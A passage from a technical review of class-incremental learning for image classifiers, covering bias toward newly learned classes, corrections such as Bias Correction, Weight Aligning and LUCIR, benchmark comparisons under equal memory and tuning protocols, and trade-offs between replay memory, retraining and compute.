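The gradient on the offset is p_k − y_k, so each picture of class k raises b_k and each picture of another class lowers it. Suppose the network in the first example starts by giving each of the 100 classes a probability of 0.01. Over its 27,000 training pictures, the gradients on a new class's offset add up to 270 − 500 = −230, and those on an old class's offset add up to 270 − 40 = +230. Training therefore raises the new offsets and lowers the old ones. The gradient on the weights is the same error multiplied by the features, so the new weight vectors tend to grow longer, which makes their logits larger.

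Part of this bias comes from class imbalance in the training set. A network that minimises cross-entropy learns how common each class is in the training set as well as what it looks like. If each new class is 12.5 times as common as each old one, the best logits for that training set include an extra ln 12.5, or about 2.5, for each new class relative to the old ones. The test set has equal numbers of every class, so the extra 2.5 causes errors.

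Distillation doesn't remove the bias toward new classes. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes and then tested it on 8,000 pictures of old classes. With cross-entropy alone, it labelled 4,027 of them as new classes and 1,333 as the wrong old class. Adding distillation reduced the errors among old classes to 1,012 but raised the number labelled as new to 4,314. Like Li and Hoiem's, their distillation loss doesn't penalise lowering all the old logits by the same amount.

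### Checking a trained network

The quickest way to check for a preference for the newest classes, which requires no images, is to plot the length (norm) of each class's weight vector and each class's offset in the order the network learned the classes. Masana and colleagues did this for iCaRL's classification layer on CIFAR-100 and found that both were higher for the most recent groups of classes. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, found the same pattern after a single incremental step. In Zhao and colleagues' plots, the lengths were roughly equal after the first step, when every class had all its data, and clearly unequal after each later step.

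The length of a class's weight vector is only a rough guide to the size of its logits. Most networks set negative features to zero before the last layer, so a large negative weight makes the vector longer but can only lower the logit. The column totals of a confusion matrix, which count how often the network predicts each class, are a more direct check for a preference for the newest classes.

If all the old data is still available, a linear probe, which retrains only the last layer on data from all classes, shows how much accuracy is lost in the classification layer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Large Scale Incremental Learning* on a network that had learned the CIFAR-100 classes in five steps. Retraining the last layer raised final accuracy from 40.3% to 60.9%.

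### Bias Correction

Wu and colleagues' own method, Bias Correction (BiC), tries to get most of that gain without the old data:

1. Before training, set aside a tenth of the exemplars and an equal number of pictures per new class.
2. Train on the rest with cross-entropy and distillation.
3. Freeze the network. Keep the old logits as they are, and replace each new logit z_k with α · z_k + β.
4. Find the α and β that minimise the cross-entropy on the pictures set aside.

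If α is 0.8 and β is −0.5, a new-class logit of 4 becomes 2.7 and loses to an old-class logit of 3.

The pictures used to set α and β must be ones the network has not trained on. The network fits its few exemplars closely and recognises them better than other pictures of the same classes, so using these exemplars would make the bias look smaller than it is.

In the last of five steps, each old class has 25 exemplars, and only two or three of them can be set aside. That still gives about 200 old pictures for estimating two numbers. Setting aside more lowers accuracy, because those exemplars no longer train the features. When Wu and colleagues set aside 40% of the exemplars instead of 10%, final accuracy fell from 56.7% to 51.2%.

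### Weight Aligning

Zhao and colleagues correct the bias without validation pictures or extra training. After each step, Weight Aligning multiplies the weights of every new class by

γ = (mean length of the old weight vectors) / (mean length of the new ones)

If the mean lengths are 0.8 for the old classes and 1.6 for the new ones, γ is 0.5. A new-class logit of 4 then falls to 2, below an old class's logit of 3. Because γ scales every new-class logit equally, the ranking among the new classes stays the same.

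Halving a negative logit raises it instead of lowering it, however, as when −4 becomes −2. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by keeping the last layer's weights at zero or above during training. Because the features are also never negative, no logit can be negative, and the length of a weight vector becomes a better guide to the size of its logits. This restriction improved accuracy on ImageNet-100.

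They also tried forcing all weight vectors to the same length during training, which gave a final accuracy of 46.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.2% for aligning them afterwards. They suspect that if the last layer can't become biased, the feature extractor becomes biased instead, which is harder to correct.

### LUCIR's classifier and margin loss

Hou and colleagues do remove the lengths during training, but they remove the length of the feature vector as well. In their method, LUCIR, the logit is

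z_k = η · cos(w_k, φ(x))

where the cosine measures the angle between the two vectors. Take the example from Weight Aligning and suppose the feature vector has length 5. The old class has a cosine of 3 / (0.8 × 5) = 0.75 and the new one has 4 / (1.6 × 5) = 0.5, so the old class wins.

The network learns the scale η during training. Without it, even a perfect match would get a low probability. If the correct class had a cosine of 1 and the other 99 classes had −1, softmax would give the correct class a probability of only 7%.

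Equal lengths don't stop a new class from pointing in nearly the same direction as an old one. LUCIR therefore adds a margin loss for each stored picture of an old class. It finds the two new classes with the highest cosines for that picture and adds, for each,

max(0.5 − cos(correct class) + cos(new class), 0)

If the correct class has a cosine of 0.75 and the two new classes have 0.5 and 0.1, the terms are 0.25 and 0, because only the first new class is too close.

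LUCIR also keeps the old classes' weights fixed and uses the feature distillation described earlier, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of the cosine classifier. *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (Mittal, Galesso and Brox, 2021) provides a rough estimate of that effect. On CIFAR-100, replacing the usual last layer with a cosine layer and adjusting the strength of distillation at each step raised average accuracy from 52.7% to 59.8%. The adjustment added only about half a point to the paper's own method, so the cosine layer probably accounts for most of the gain.

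### Class counts and balanced losses

The simplest correction divides each class's probability by its number of training pictures. If a new class with 500 pictures gets a probability of 0.8 and an old one with 40 gets 0.1, the results are 0.0016 and 0.0025, so the prediction changes to the old class. Dividing by the count is equivalent to subtracting its logarithm from the class's logit, which cancels the extra 2.5 calculated above. The correction needs no validation pictures or further training, but it assumes that the bias depends only on the counts, which may not be true of a network that has memorised its exemplars.

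Other methods prevent the bias during training. *SS-IL* (2020) traces it to the softmax that old and new classes share, and combines separate softmaxes with batches that keep a fixed ratio of old to new pictures. Mittal and colleagues use two batches for each gradient step:

- A batch of new pictures, with a cross-entropy loss over the new classes only. These pictures no longer push the old logits down.
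- A batch from a small set with equal numbers of pictures from every class, old and new. Its cross-entropy loss covers all classes, so the network learns to compare old with new.

Both batches also have a distillation loss. Mittal and colleagues found that the separate softmax greatly reduced the difference in weight lengths but didn't remove it. Lowering the learning rate after the first step removed most of the remaining difference.

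### Gains in the original papers

The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-100 with and without each correction. Weight Aligning appears twice because Zhao and colleagues also tested it without distillation. The figures for the class-count correction come from Belouadah and colleagues, who added it to plain replay.

| Correction | Test | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Correction | 5 steps of 20 classes | Final | 40.3 | 56.7 |
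| Weight Aligning | 5 steps of 20 | Final | 42.9 | 59.2 |
| Weight Aligning, no distillation | 5 steps of 20 | Final | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| Separate softmax | 50 classes, then 5 steps of 10 | Average | 52.7 | 60.9 |
| Separate softmax, both with a lower learning rate | 50 classes, then 5 steps of 10 | Average | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| Division by class counts | 10 steps of 10 | Average, top-5 | 82.4 | 86.4 |

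The two rows for Weight Aligning may help explain why researchers disagree about distillation with exemplars. Distillation made no real difference to the uncorrected network (43.3% without it, 42.9% with it) but added 8.4 points to the corrected one. Distillation helps the network tell old classes apart, which is of little use while new classes score higher than all the old ones.

The results with a lower learning rate may be less general, because that test starts with half the classes.

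Hou and colleagues compared LUCIR with iCaRL, also starting from 50 classes. When the other 50 arrived in a single step, LUCIR scored 62.3% and iCaRL 59.1%. LUCIR finished more than six points ahead when they arrived in ten steps, and more than 13 points ahead on ImageNet-1000, also with ten steps after the initial training.

Most of the ImageNet results compare complete methods, so they don't isolate the correction's effect. One exception is division by class counts, which raised average top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-1000 from 79.4% to 84.3% over ten steps. Also over ten steps, Bias Correction reached a final top-5 accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 52.0% for EEIL and 44.0% for iCaRL. Wu and colleagues also tested Bias Correction on photographs of 10,000 people, where it finished at 88.0% and iCaRL at 65.6%.

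Weight Aligning reached 81.1% on ImageNet-1000, almost eight points more than Bias Correction. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to training on all the exemplars instead of setting some aside. But the two methods scored about the same on ImageNet-100 (84.1% and 84.4%), where each old class had just as few exemplars, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### What later comparisons found

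The five-step CIFAR-100 test by Masana and colleagues, described earlier, also included Bias Correction and LUCIR. Plain replay scored 40.9%, close to the 39.8% that Wu and colleagues had found, but Bias Correction scored only 45.7%, compared with 56.7% in Wu and colleagues' test. LUCIR reached 47.3%, about the same as EEIL. Masana and colleagues chose the settings at each step using only the data available at that point, which may explain part of the difference. It is therefore safer to expect Bias Correction to add about five points than the 17 that Wu and colleagues found.

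Removing more of the bias didn't guarantee higher accuracy in these tests. EEIL and LUCIR scored highest, although both still favoured recent classes. Bias Correction overcorrected and favoured old classes, probably because it had so few validation pictures. The confusion matrix is therefore worth checking again after a correction.

The ranking also changed with the data. LUCIR finished at 73.0% in the test on faces described earlier, about four points above plain replay, but it fell behind plain replay in the 25-step test on ImageNet-1000. Masana and colleagues also trained networks on six very different datasets in turn, including flowers, cars and aircraft, with five exemplars per class. No method was clearly better than plain replay. They think the main problem was that the network had never learned to compare classes from different datasets.

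Belouadah and colleagues compared methods in 20 combinations of dataset, memory size and number of steps. With exemplars chosen by herding, dividing by class counts did best overall, narrowly ahead of the method in *ScaIL* (Belouadah, 2020), which reuses the weights each class had when it was new and rescales them to match those of the newest classes. Bias Correction and LUCIR came next. With random exemplars, dividing by class counts fell behind the other three.

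### Where the corrections fail

Bias Correction can do more harm than good when the memory is very small. In the 50-step test described earlier, it averaged only 19.6% with 250 exemplars, while plain replay averaged 54.8%. By the last step there were only two or three exemplars per old class, so a tenth of the memory couldn't represent them all. LUCIR can run without exemplars, but its cosine layer doesn't prevent the bias on its own. In Belouadah and colleagues' ten-step test without exemplars, LUCIR labelled 73% of the old CIFAR-100 pictures as new classes.

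Weight Aligning applies one factor to all the new classes and leaves the old ones unchanged, so it can't correct a bias among the old groups, such as one that favours the eighth group over the second. Distillation can pass such a bias on, because a teacher that favours its own newest classes produces targets that favour them too. *SS-IL* reports that distilling over all old classes together preserves this bias, while distilling each group separately avoids it. EEIL's cross-distilled loss already uses a separate distillation term for each group.

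Another method, IL2M, corrects each old class individually. It stores the average probability the network gave the class when it was new and compares it with the current average on the exemplars. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, it multiplies the class's probability by 4, with a further adjustment for the network's overall confidence. It applies this correction only when the top prediction is a new class. The current average is noisy when there are only a handful of exemplars, and it is probably too high because the network has trained on them.

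No change to the logits can restore information that the features no longer contain. In Wu and colleagues' test, even a last layer retrained on all the data reached only 60.9% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report 70.1% for joint training with the same type of network, so any correction to the last layer would probably have left a gap of about nine points. Mittal and colleagues measured this gap directly for their own method and found 9.7 points.

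They also found that the gap depends partly on how the network trains before any new classes arrive. When they trained on the first 50 classes for 500 passes instead of 100, average accuracy over the whole test fell from 65.4% to 62.9%. Heavier data augmentation narrowed the gap to 6.7 points and raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 71.7%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and often improves ordinary classifiers, widened the gap to 16 points.

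## Comparing methods fairly

Most of the results so far come from papers that each compared a new method with a few older ones, using their own network, memory rule and class order. Zhou and colleagues reran 17 methods under a common protocol, so their survey is the best single source for a ranking. But the ranking changes when stored networks count as memory, and some methods do worse when their settings are chosen on other classes.

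### One protocol for all methods

The results below are for ten steps of ten classes, with networks trained from scratch. Methods that replay old pictures store 2,000 of them in total, chosen by herding. The network is a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, and it trains for 170 epochs per step. Accuracy is top-1, and the averages include the first step. "Weights" is the number of weights in the network after the last step, in millions.

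| Method | CIFAR-100: weights | Average | Final | ImageNet-100: weights | Average | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.46 | 26.3 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 26.2 | 9.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.46 | 43.6 | 23.3 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 33.1 |
| Plain replay | 0.46 | 59.3 | 41.0 | 11.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| PODNet | 0.46 | 55.2 | 36.8 | 11.2 | 64.0 | 45.4 |
| iCaRL | 0.46 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 11.2 | 67.1 | 51.0 |
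| Bias Correction | 0.46 | 65.1 | 50.8 | 11.2 | 65.1 | 42.4 |
| Weight Aligning | 0.46 | 67.1 | 52.3 | 11.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| FOSTER | 0.46 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 11.2 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| MEMO | 3.62 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 61.0 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 4.60 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 111.7 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

On CIFAR-100, replay alone raises final accuracy by 32 points over plain fine-tuning. iCaRL adds another 8.5 points, Weight Aligning about three more, and the two methods that grow the network about six more. Methods that grow the network also lead on ImageNet-1000, though the survey gives those results only as graphs.

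PODNet scores below plain replay on CIFAR-100 here, but the protocol doesn't suit it. When the network starts with 50 classes and adds ten per step, PODNet finishes at 55.2% and plain replay at 41.3%.

Bias Correction barely beats plain replay on ImageNet-100, probably because it overcorrects. Right after each step, its accuracy on the new classes averages 36 points below that of a jointly trained network. With five steps of 20 classes, its final accuracy is 66.9%, two points above Weight Aligning.

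The survey used a single class order, so differences of a point or two mean little. Three of its authors helped develop both FOSTER and MEMO, which makes an independent comparison more valuable but is no reason to distrust the numbers.

None of the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed earlier matches this protocol closely enough to be added to the table. Subedi's comes closest, but it trains on fewer images per class, and iCaRL finished seven points lower there than in the survey. Uniform Herding beat iCaRL in Subedi's study but would appear worse than iCaRL in this table.

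### Methods that add network parts

At each step, Dynamically Expandable Representation freezes the existing feature extractor and trains a new one beside it. It joins the features from all the extractors into one list, which feeds a newly trained classification layer. A ResNet-32 produces 64 features, so the layer has 640 inputs after ten steps. An extractor that learned to detect wheels and windows from pictures of cars keeps detecting them, while the next one learns features that help recognise cats. An extra loss term trains the new extractor to tell new classes from old ones.

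FOSTER also trains a second extractor, but then distils both into one network of the original size. This keeps its memory constant but requires an extra round of distillation in every step. MEMO shares the early layers across all steps and adds only new late layers, because early layers change little from one group of classes to the next. This saves only about a fifth of the weights, since most weights are in the late layers.

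Freezing old extractors protects old classes well but can make new ones harder to learn. On ImageNet-100, forgetting was 6 points for Dynamically Expandable Representation, which freezes its old extractors, 30 for FOSTER and 55 for plain replay. But Dynamically Expandable Representation's accuracy on newly learned classes was 13 points lower than with joint training, though on CIFAR-100 the gap was only two points. FOSTER's accuracy on new ImageNet-100 classes was about a point higher than with joint training, but a network can achieve this by being biased towards new classes.

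### Counting networks as well as pictures

After ten steps, Dynamically Expandable Representation has ten times as many weights as iCaRL, and it needs all of them to classify a picture. iCaRL could use the same space for more exemplars. For a ResNet-32, the conversion is:

- The network has 463,504 weights at four bytes each, or 1,854,016 bytes.
- An uncompressed CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours at one byte each, or 3,072 bytes.
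- 1,854,016 / 3,072 ≈ 603 pictures.

Nine extra extractors therefore take as much space as about 5,400 pictures. Zhou and colleagues gave the methods with a single network 7,431 exemplars instead of 2,000, which brings every method to 23.5 MB. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-18 takes as much space as 297 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and the same calculation gives 4,671 exemplars. MEMO also gets some extra exemplars, because its network is smaller than Dynamically Expandable Representation's.

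Final accuracy with equal memory was:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 20 steps (41.2 MB) | CIFAR-100, 10 steps (23.5 MB) | ImageNet-100, 10 steps (713 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 61.1 | 55.6 | 53.7 |
| iCaRL | 61.9 | 58.5 | 51.6 |
| Bias Correction | 61.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| Weight Aligning | 63.2 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| FOSTER | 62.8 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| MEMO | 63.0 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 57.9 | 60.3 | 67.1 |

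On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, the lead of Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER) over iCaRL shrinks from 9.1 points to 1.7, and MEMO comes first. In 20 steps, DER finishes last in this table, three points behind plain replay, although it was 15 points ahead of plain replay when each method had 2,000 exemplars. On ImageNet-100, DER still leads by three points.

Image size probably explains much of this difference. In the 20-step test, a method with a single network can store 13,466 images, or 27% of the CIFAR-100 training set. On ImageNet-100, the larger budget of 713 MB holds less than 4% of the training images.

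Small gaps in this table are unreliable. Dynamically Expandable Representation used the same network and 2,000 exemplars in both comparisons, yet its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 58.6% in one and 60.3% in the other with ten steps, and 54.0% and 57.9% with 20 steps. Its three-point deficit to plain replay could therefore be noise, but the loss of a 15-point lead is too large to be explained that way.

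#### Smaller budgets

Methods that grow the network need a fairly large memory budget. At 7.6 MB, enough for one ResNet-32 and 2,000 pictures, they can only use networks with two convolutional layers, which do badly even on the first group of classes. At 12.4 MB they can use 14-layer ResNets and already beat the other methods.

Zhou and colleagues summarise such results by the area under a curve of accuracy against memory. Dividing that area by the width of the memory range gives the average accuracy across those memory sizes, which is easier to interpret. For final accuracy on CIFAR-100 between 7.6 and 23.5 MB, this average is about 57% for FOSTER and MEMO, 56% for Dynamically Expandable Representation and Weight Aligning, 54% for iCaRL and 50% for plain replay. Someone who doesn't yet know how much memory a device will have could therefore choose Weight Aligning, which is much simpler,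 and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

#### What the conversion leaves out

The conversion assumes uncompressed pictures and four-byte weights. If compression reduced ImageNet pictures to a tenth of their size, a ResNet-18 would take up as much memory as about 3,000 pictures instead of 297, which would favour replay. Storing the weights at two bytes each would halve that number.

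Pictures can also be stored at a lower resolution. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) kept the memory size fixed and shrank the pictures drastically so that more would fit. This raised the final accuracy of replay systems by 6% to 67%, so even methods given the same number of megabytes may not use them equally well.

Storing something other than pictures did not help much in Zhou and colleagues' survey. They gave each of three kinds of replay 12.8 MB, enough for a classifier plus either 3,759 pictures, 45,108 feature vectors or a picture generator. The generator failed because it also forgot old classes. Feature vectors alone could not compete with pictures, but a mixture of the two could.

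Equal memory also doesn't mean equal computing, because training on more exemplars takes considerably longer.

### Tuning on one set of classes and testing on another

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that the tester must choose, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of distillation. Researchers usually try many settings on the whole sequence of steps, keep the best ones, and report results on the same classes. A deployed system can't do this, because it would need pictures of classes that haven't arrived yet.

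Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, argue that this practice makes methods look better than they are. They also point out that many papers chose settings directly on the test pictures, including those that introduced Bias Correction, Weight Aligning, PODNet, Dynamically Expandable Representation and FOSTER. Their alternative has two phases:

1. Take one dataset for tuning and another for testing, with the same number of steps and the same group sizes.
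2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, and train the method with each of them on five class orders of the tuning data.
3. Keep the combination with the highest harmonic mean of average and final accuracy.
4. Apply it unchanged to the test dataset, again with five class orders.

Tuning one method for one test format thus takes 150 full training sequences. Cha and Cho ran more than 8,000 experiments, some with pretrained networks.

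For networks trained from scratch, they split ImageNet and CIFAR-100 into sets with no classes in common. In some tests, both phases used the same source of pictures. In others, they tuned on CIFAR pictures and tested on ImageNet pictures, or the reverse. The memory held 2,000 exemplars for 100 classes and 1,000 for 50. The table gives final accuracy after ten equal steps, with the standard deviation over class orders in brackets:

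| Method | ImageNet, tuned on ImageNet (100 classes) | CIFAR, tuned on CIFAR (50 classes) | ImageNet, tuned on CIFAR (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.3 (1.1) | 45.4 (2.2) | 42.5 (0.5) |
| iCaRL | 42.4 (1.5) | 47.1 (2.8) | 42.4 (1.0) |
| Bias Correction | 58.8 (1.0) | 52.8 (2.8) | 49.5 (1.2) |
| Weight Aligning | 59.9 (1.2) | 54.9 (2.1) | 53.6 (1.5) |
| PODNet | 57.5 (0.9) | 51.2 (1.8) | 51.7 (1.2) |
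| FOSTER | 61.5 (1.0) | 60.0 (2.7) | 62.1 (1.8) |
| BEEF | failed | 57.2 (1.5) | failed |
| MEMO | 61.9 (0.8) | 60.7 (2.4) | 54.9 (1.6) |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 70.2 (0.5) | 63.5 (2.0) | 63.4 (1.0) |

Dynamically Expandable Representation kept its lead best, with the highest final accuracy in all five ten-step tests, by 1.3 to 8.3 points. It also came first in four of five more tests that started with half the classes, though BEEF was within a point of it in one. FOSTER beat it in the fifth, 65.3% to 64.8%. However, all methods had the same number of exemplars in these tests, so the results don't resolve the objection about memory.

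iCaRL did much worse than in the survey. Plain replay finished ahead of it in eight of the ten tests, though three of those leads were under half a point. In the survey, iCaRL led by 8.5 points on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet-100.

#### How far the results support the criticism

Cha and Cho conclude that the newest methods have been greatly overestimated. They describe FOSTER and MEMO as significantly worse than Weight Aligning, Bias Correction and PODNet in the 100-class ImageNet test. This is true of FOSTER's average accuracy, which was 68.4% against 72.9% for Weight Aligning, but not of MEMO's, which was 71.4% and within its standard deviation of the older methods. Both FOSTER and MEMO had higher final accuracy than all three older methods, as the table shows.

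A clearer test of sensitivity is to compare results on the same CIFAR classes with settings tuned on CIFAR and then with settings tuned on ImageNet. For the format that starts with half the classes, final accuracy was:

| Method | Tuned on CIFAR | Tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.0 | 42.3 |
| Bias Correction | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Weight Aligning | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| PODNet | 62.6 | 61.3 |
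| FOSTER | 66.5 | 65.3 |
| MEMO | 64.6 | 50.6 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 68.0 | 64.8 |

Bias Correction lost almost 19 points and MEMO lost 14, while FOSTER and PODNet each lost little more than one. Sensitivity to tuning is therefore a serious problem for some methods, but newer methods are not consistently more sensitive than older ones.

Thirty random combinations may also be too few. On the 100-class tuning data, the published settings for FOSTER gave 60.7% final and 70.0% average accuracy, while the settings the search selected gave 58.4% and 72.0%. By Cha and Cho's own criterion, the harmonic mean, the published settings were slightly better. The same is true of MEMO. Some of the poor results may therefore come from an unlucky search rather than a method that fails to generalise.

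#### Time, size and failed runs

Cha and Cho also compared training time and network size in the ten-step test on CIFAR classes. Dynamically Expandable Representation was the most accurate and trained relatively quickly, but the number of weights it uses grows in proportion to the number of steps, which Cha and Cho consider inefficient. Bias Correction, BEEF and MEMO took as long or longer to train and were less accurate.

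Even with its published settings, BEEF often failed to finish because its training loss stopped being a valid number for some class orders. An average over successful runs would hide these failures, which matter a great deal to anyone who can run each step only once.

The tests with pretrained networks showed another kind of instability. RanPAC, which keeps the pretrained features and classifies with a random projection of them, was usually the best of six methods. But in one 20-step test, its average accuracy was 67.7% while its final accuracy was 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

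Cha and Cho acknowledge that their protocol takes a lot of computation and assumes that the number of steps and the group sizes are known in advance. A product team could still use a small version of it by building a practice sequence from public data that resembles the expected classes, tuning on that sequence, and then keeping the settings fixed.

### Training on the memory alone

A comparison can also mislead because its baselines are weak. In 2020, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, in *GDumb*, proposed a baseline that makes no attempt to preserve old knowledge in the network. It has two parts:

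- A sampler stores pictures as they arrive and keeps the classes balanced. When the memory is full, it makes room by discarding a random picture from the class that has the most.
- When someone needs a classifier, a new network trains from scratch on the stored pictures and nothing else.

GDumb can't forget in the usual sense, because it carries no weights from one step to the next. Its score shows how much accuracy the stored pictures alone can provide. A replay method with the same memory also has the old network and all the new pictures, so if it scores no higher than GDumb, it has gained nothing from having both.

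Many methods failed this test. GDumb beat leading methods of the time in the settings they were designed for. These included iCaRL and gradient episodic memory, in tests where the network sees each new picture only once. Such tests put methods that learn as they go at a disadvantage, because GDumb can train on its stored pictures repeatedly. With 500 stored pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Prabhu and colleagues measured 28% accuracy after eight passes, 44% after 128 and 48% after 512.

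*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) rejects GDumb as a valid continual learning strategy because it retrains from scratch for every new task. This objection matters if retraining is too slow for the application, but it doesn't justify a lower score from a more complicated method.

The stronger objection is that GDumb needs a large memory for each class. Bobiev, Khan and Kazmi (2021), in *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers*, compared it with replay plus Bias Correction in ten steps on CIFAR-100. Both methods trained a small classifier on features from a frozen, pretrained network, so these final accuracies are not comparable with those in the other tables:

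| Exemplars in total | GDumb | Replay with Bias Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| 1,000 | 39.9 | 49.0 |
| 2,000 | 48.7 | 54.7 |

The gap grows from 6 points to almost 19 as the memory shrinks. More classes have the same effect as less memory, because 500 pictures come to 50 per class for CIFAR-10 but only five for CIFAR-100. With no stored pictures, GDumb does no better than chance. The number of steps hardly affects its accuracy. With 2,000 stored pictures, it scored between 47.8% and 48.7% whether the classes arrived in 5, 10 or 20 steps.

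Some of the same researchers later tested the features that networks learn in single-pass training. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) replaces those features with a fixed random transformation of the raw pixels, which consistently did better than the features from methods designed for single-pass training. A comparison of single-pass methods should therefore include this baseline as well as GDumb, because each tests a different part of the system.

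### A checklist for reading a results table

- Protocol: Check the number of steps, the size of the first group, the network, and whether accuracy is top-1 or top-5. Scores copied from other papers need the same check.
- Memory: Add up everything the system keeps between steps, including networks, exemplars, stored features and statistics. Then ask how a single network would do if it could spend the same number of bytes on pictures.
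- Computing: Look for training time on the same hardware, or at least the number of passes and the number of pictures in each. The cost of choosing settings belongs in the total.
- Class orders: Look for at least three different orders and a standard deviation over them. Repeating one order with different random seeds is not a substitute, and failed runs should be reported.
- Tuning data: Find out which pictures the authors used to choose the settings. Settings from other classes are the best evidence for a new application, and settings from the test pictures are the weakest.
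- Baselines: The table should include plain replay and GDumb with the same memory, and joint training as an upper reference point. All of them need the same data augmentation and as much tuning as the new method.

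## Deciding between a small memory, a large memory, retraining and a pre-trained network

Most of the methods compared so far assume that a system can keep only about 20 pictures of each old class. For CIFAR-100 that is 4% of the training data, although the whole training set is only 154 MB uncompressed. A team that can keep more may be better off replaying far more pictures or retraining from scratch. A pre-trained network, one already trained on a large image collection, may need no old pictures.

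### What storage and computing cost

*Forget Forgetting* argues that processor time, not storage, is the scarce resource. It quotes Amazon's cloud prices of less than $25 a month to store a terabyte and over $30 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, processors widely used to train neural networks. One hour on that machine therefore costs more than storing 6,500 copies of CIFAR-100 for a month.

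Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, made the same argument with Google's prices. The first three rows of the table show the memory and training that earlier methods used. The last row is for their own test, which stores every picture but limits training:

| Dataset | Stored data | Storage for one month | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 MB | 0.02 cents | $8 to $15 |
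| ImageNet-100 | 0.3 to 1 GB | 2 cents | $50 |
| ImageNet-1000 | 33 GB | 66 cents | $500 |
| ImageNet with 2,000 classes | 400 GB | $10 | $35 |

Storage is billed monthly, though, and a training run only once, so in the last row storage would cost as much as the training after three and a half months. The argument is strongest for systems that train often or for a long time.

### Accuracy with a larger memory

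To see what extra storage buys, the researchers behind *Forget Forgetting* trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, with between 20 and 500 exemplars per class. At 500, the memory holds all the old data. They chose settings with the tuning protocol of Cha and Cho, who are both among the paper's authors. Average incremental accuracy over five runs was:

| Method | 20 per class (4%) | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) | 500 (100%) |
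|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 66.1 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| iCaRL | 50.0 | 66.2 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| Bias Correction | 53.7 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| Weight Aligning | 61.3 | 66.9 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| MEMO | 62.0 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.1 |

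With 20 exemplars per class, plain replay scores almost 13 points below Weight Aligning and 18 below FOSTER. It matches Bias Correction at 100 exemplars per class and Weight Aligning at 200. It passes MEMO and Dynamically Expandable Representation only at 400, by about a tenth of a point, and never matches FOSTER.

In the paper's table, plain replay matches most of the best methods when the memory holds most of the old data. When the memory holds 40% of that data, plain replay still trails all three methods that add network parts by two or three points. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that plain replay outperforms the best methods once memory is abundant.

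Results on ImageNet-100 were similar. Plain replay slightly outperformed Dynamically Expandable Representation at 500 exemplars per class, or 38% of the data, and matched MEMO at 600. FOSTER still scored 1.7 points higher.

A large memory also makes the number of steps matter less. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 steps instead of ten, plain replay lost 3.9 points with 20 exemplars per class but only 0.7 with 200, while Weight Aligning lost 9.0 and 1.1 respectively. This matters for a product whose owner can't predict how many updates it will need.

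### How training time grows

Every stored picture adds to the training time. In ten steps on CIFAR-100, each step brings 5,000 new pictures, and the number of old classes rises from 0 to 90. If the memory holds m pictures per class, one pass through the training data of every step covers

50,000 + 450·m

pictures in total. That comes to 59,000 pictures with 20 per class, 140,000 with 200, 230,000 with 400 and 275,000 with 500. Retraining from scratch on all the data at every step also takes 275,000.

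With the same number of passes over the data, replaying 200 pictures per class takes about half as much computation as full retraining, but replaying 400 saves only 16%. A memory that holds nearly all the old pictures saves much computation only if the existing network needs fewer passes than a new one would.

Plain replay compares more favourably with elaborate methods such as FOSTER, which took four to five times as long to train. Going from 20 to 200 exemplars per class makes plain replay take only about 2.4 times as long. Plain replay with 200 exemplars per class is more accurate than FOSTER with 20 (71.6% against 66.2%), and it also trains faster if FOSTER's slowdown is similar at small memory sizes. If so, for a team that can store the pictures, the combination of speed and accuracy is a better reason to choose plain replay than accuracy alone.

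### Loss of plasticity

As the memory grew, the networks in these tests became less accurate on the newest classes. *Forget Forgetting* attributes this to a loss of plasticity. In the tenth step, new pictures make up 74% of the training data when the memory holds 20 exemplars per class, but only 10% when it holds 500. The network already classifies most old pictures well, so their gradients are small. If those gradients were zero, the average gradient with 500 exemplars per class would be a tenth of the average over the new pictures alone.

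The paper also argues that updates shrink because old and new gradients point in similar directions. That seems wrong, since such gradients add up rather than cancel. Dilution by old pictures is the simpler explanation.

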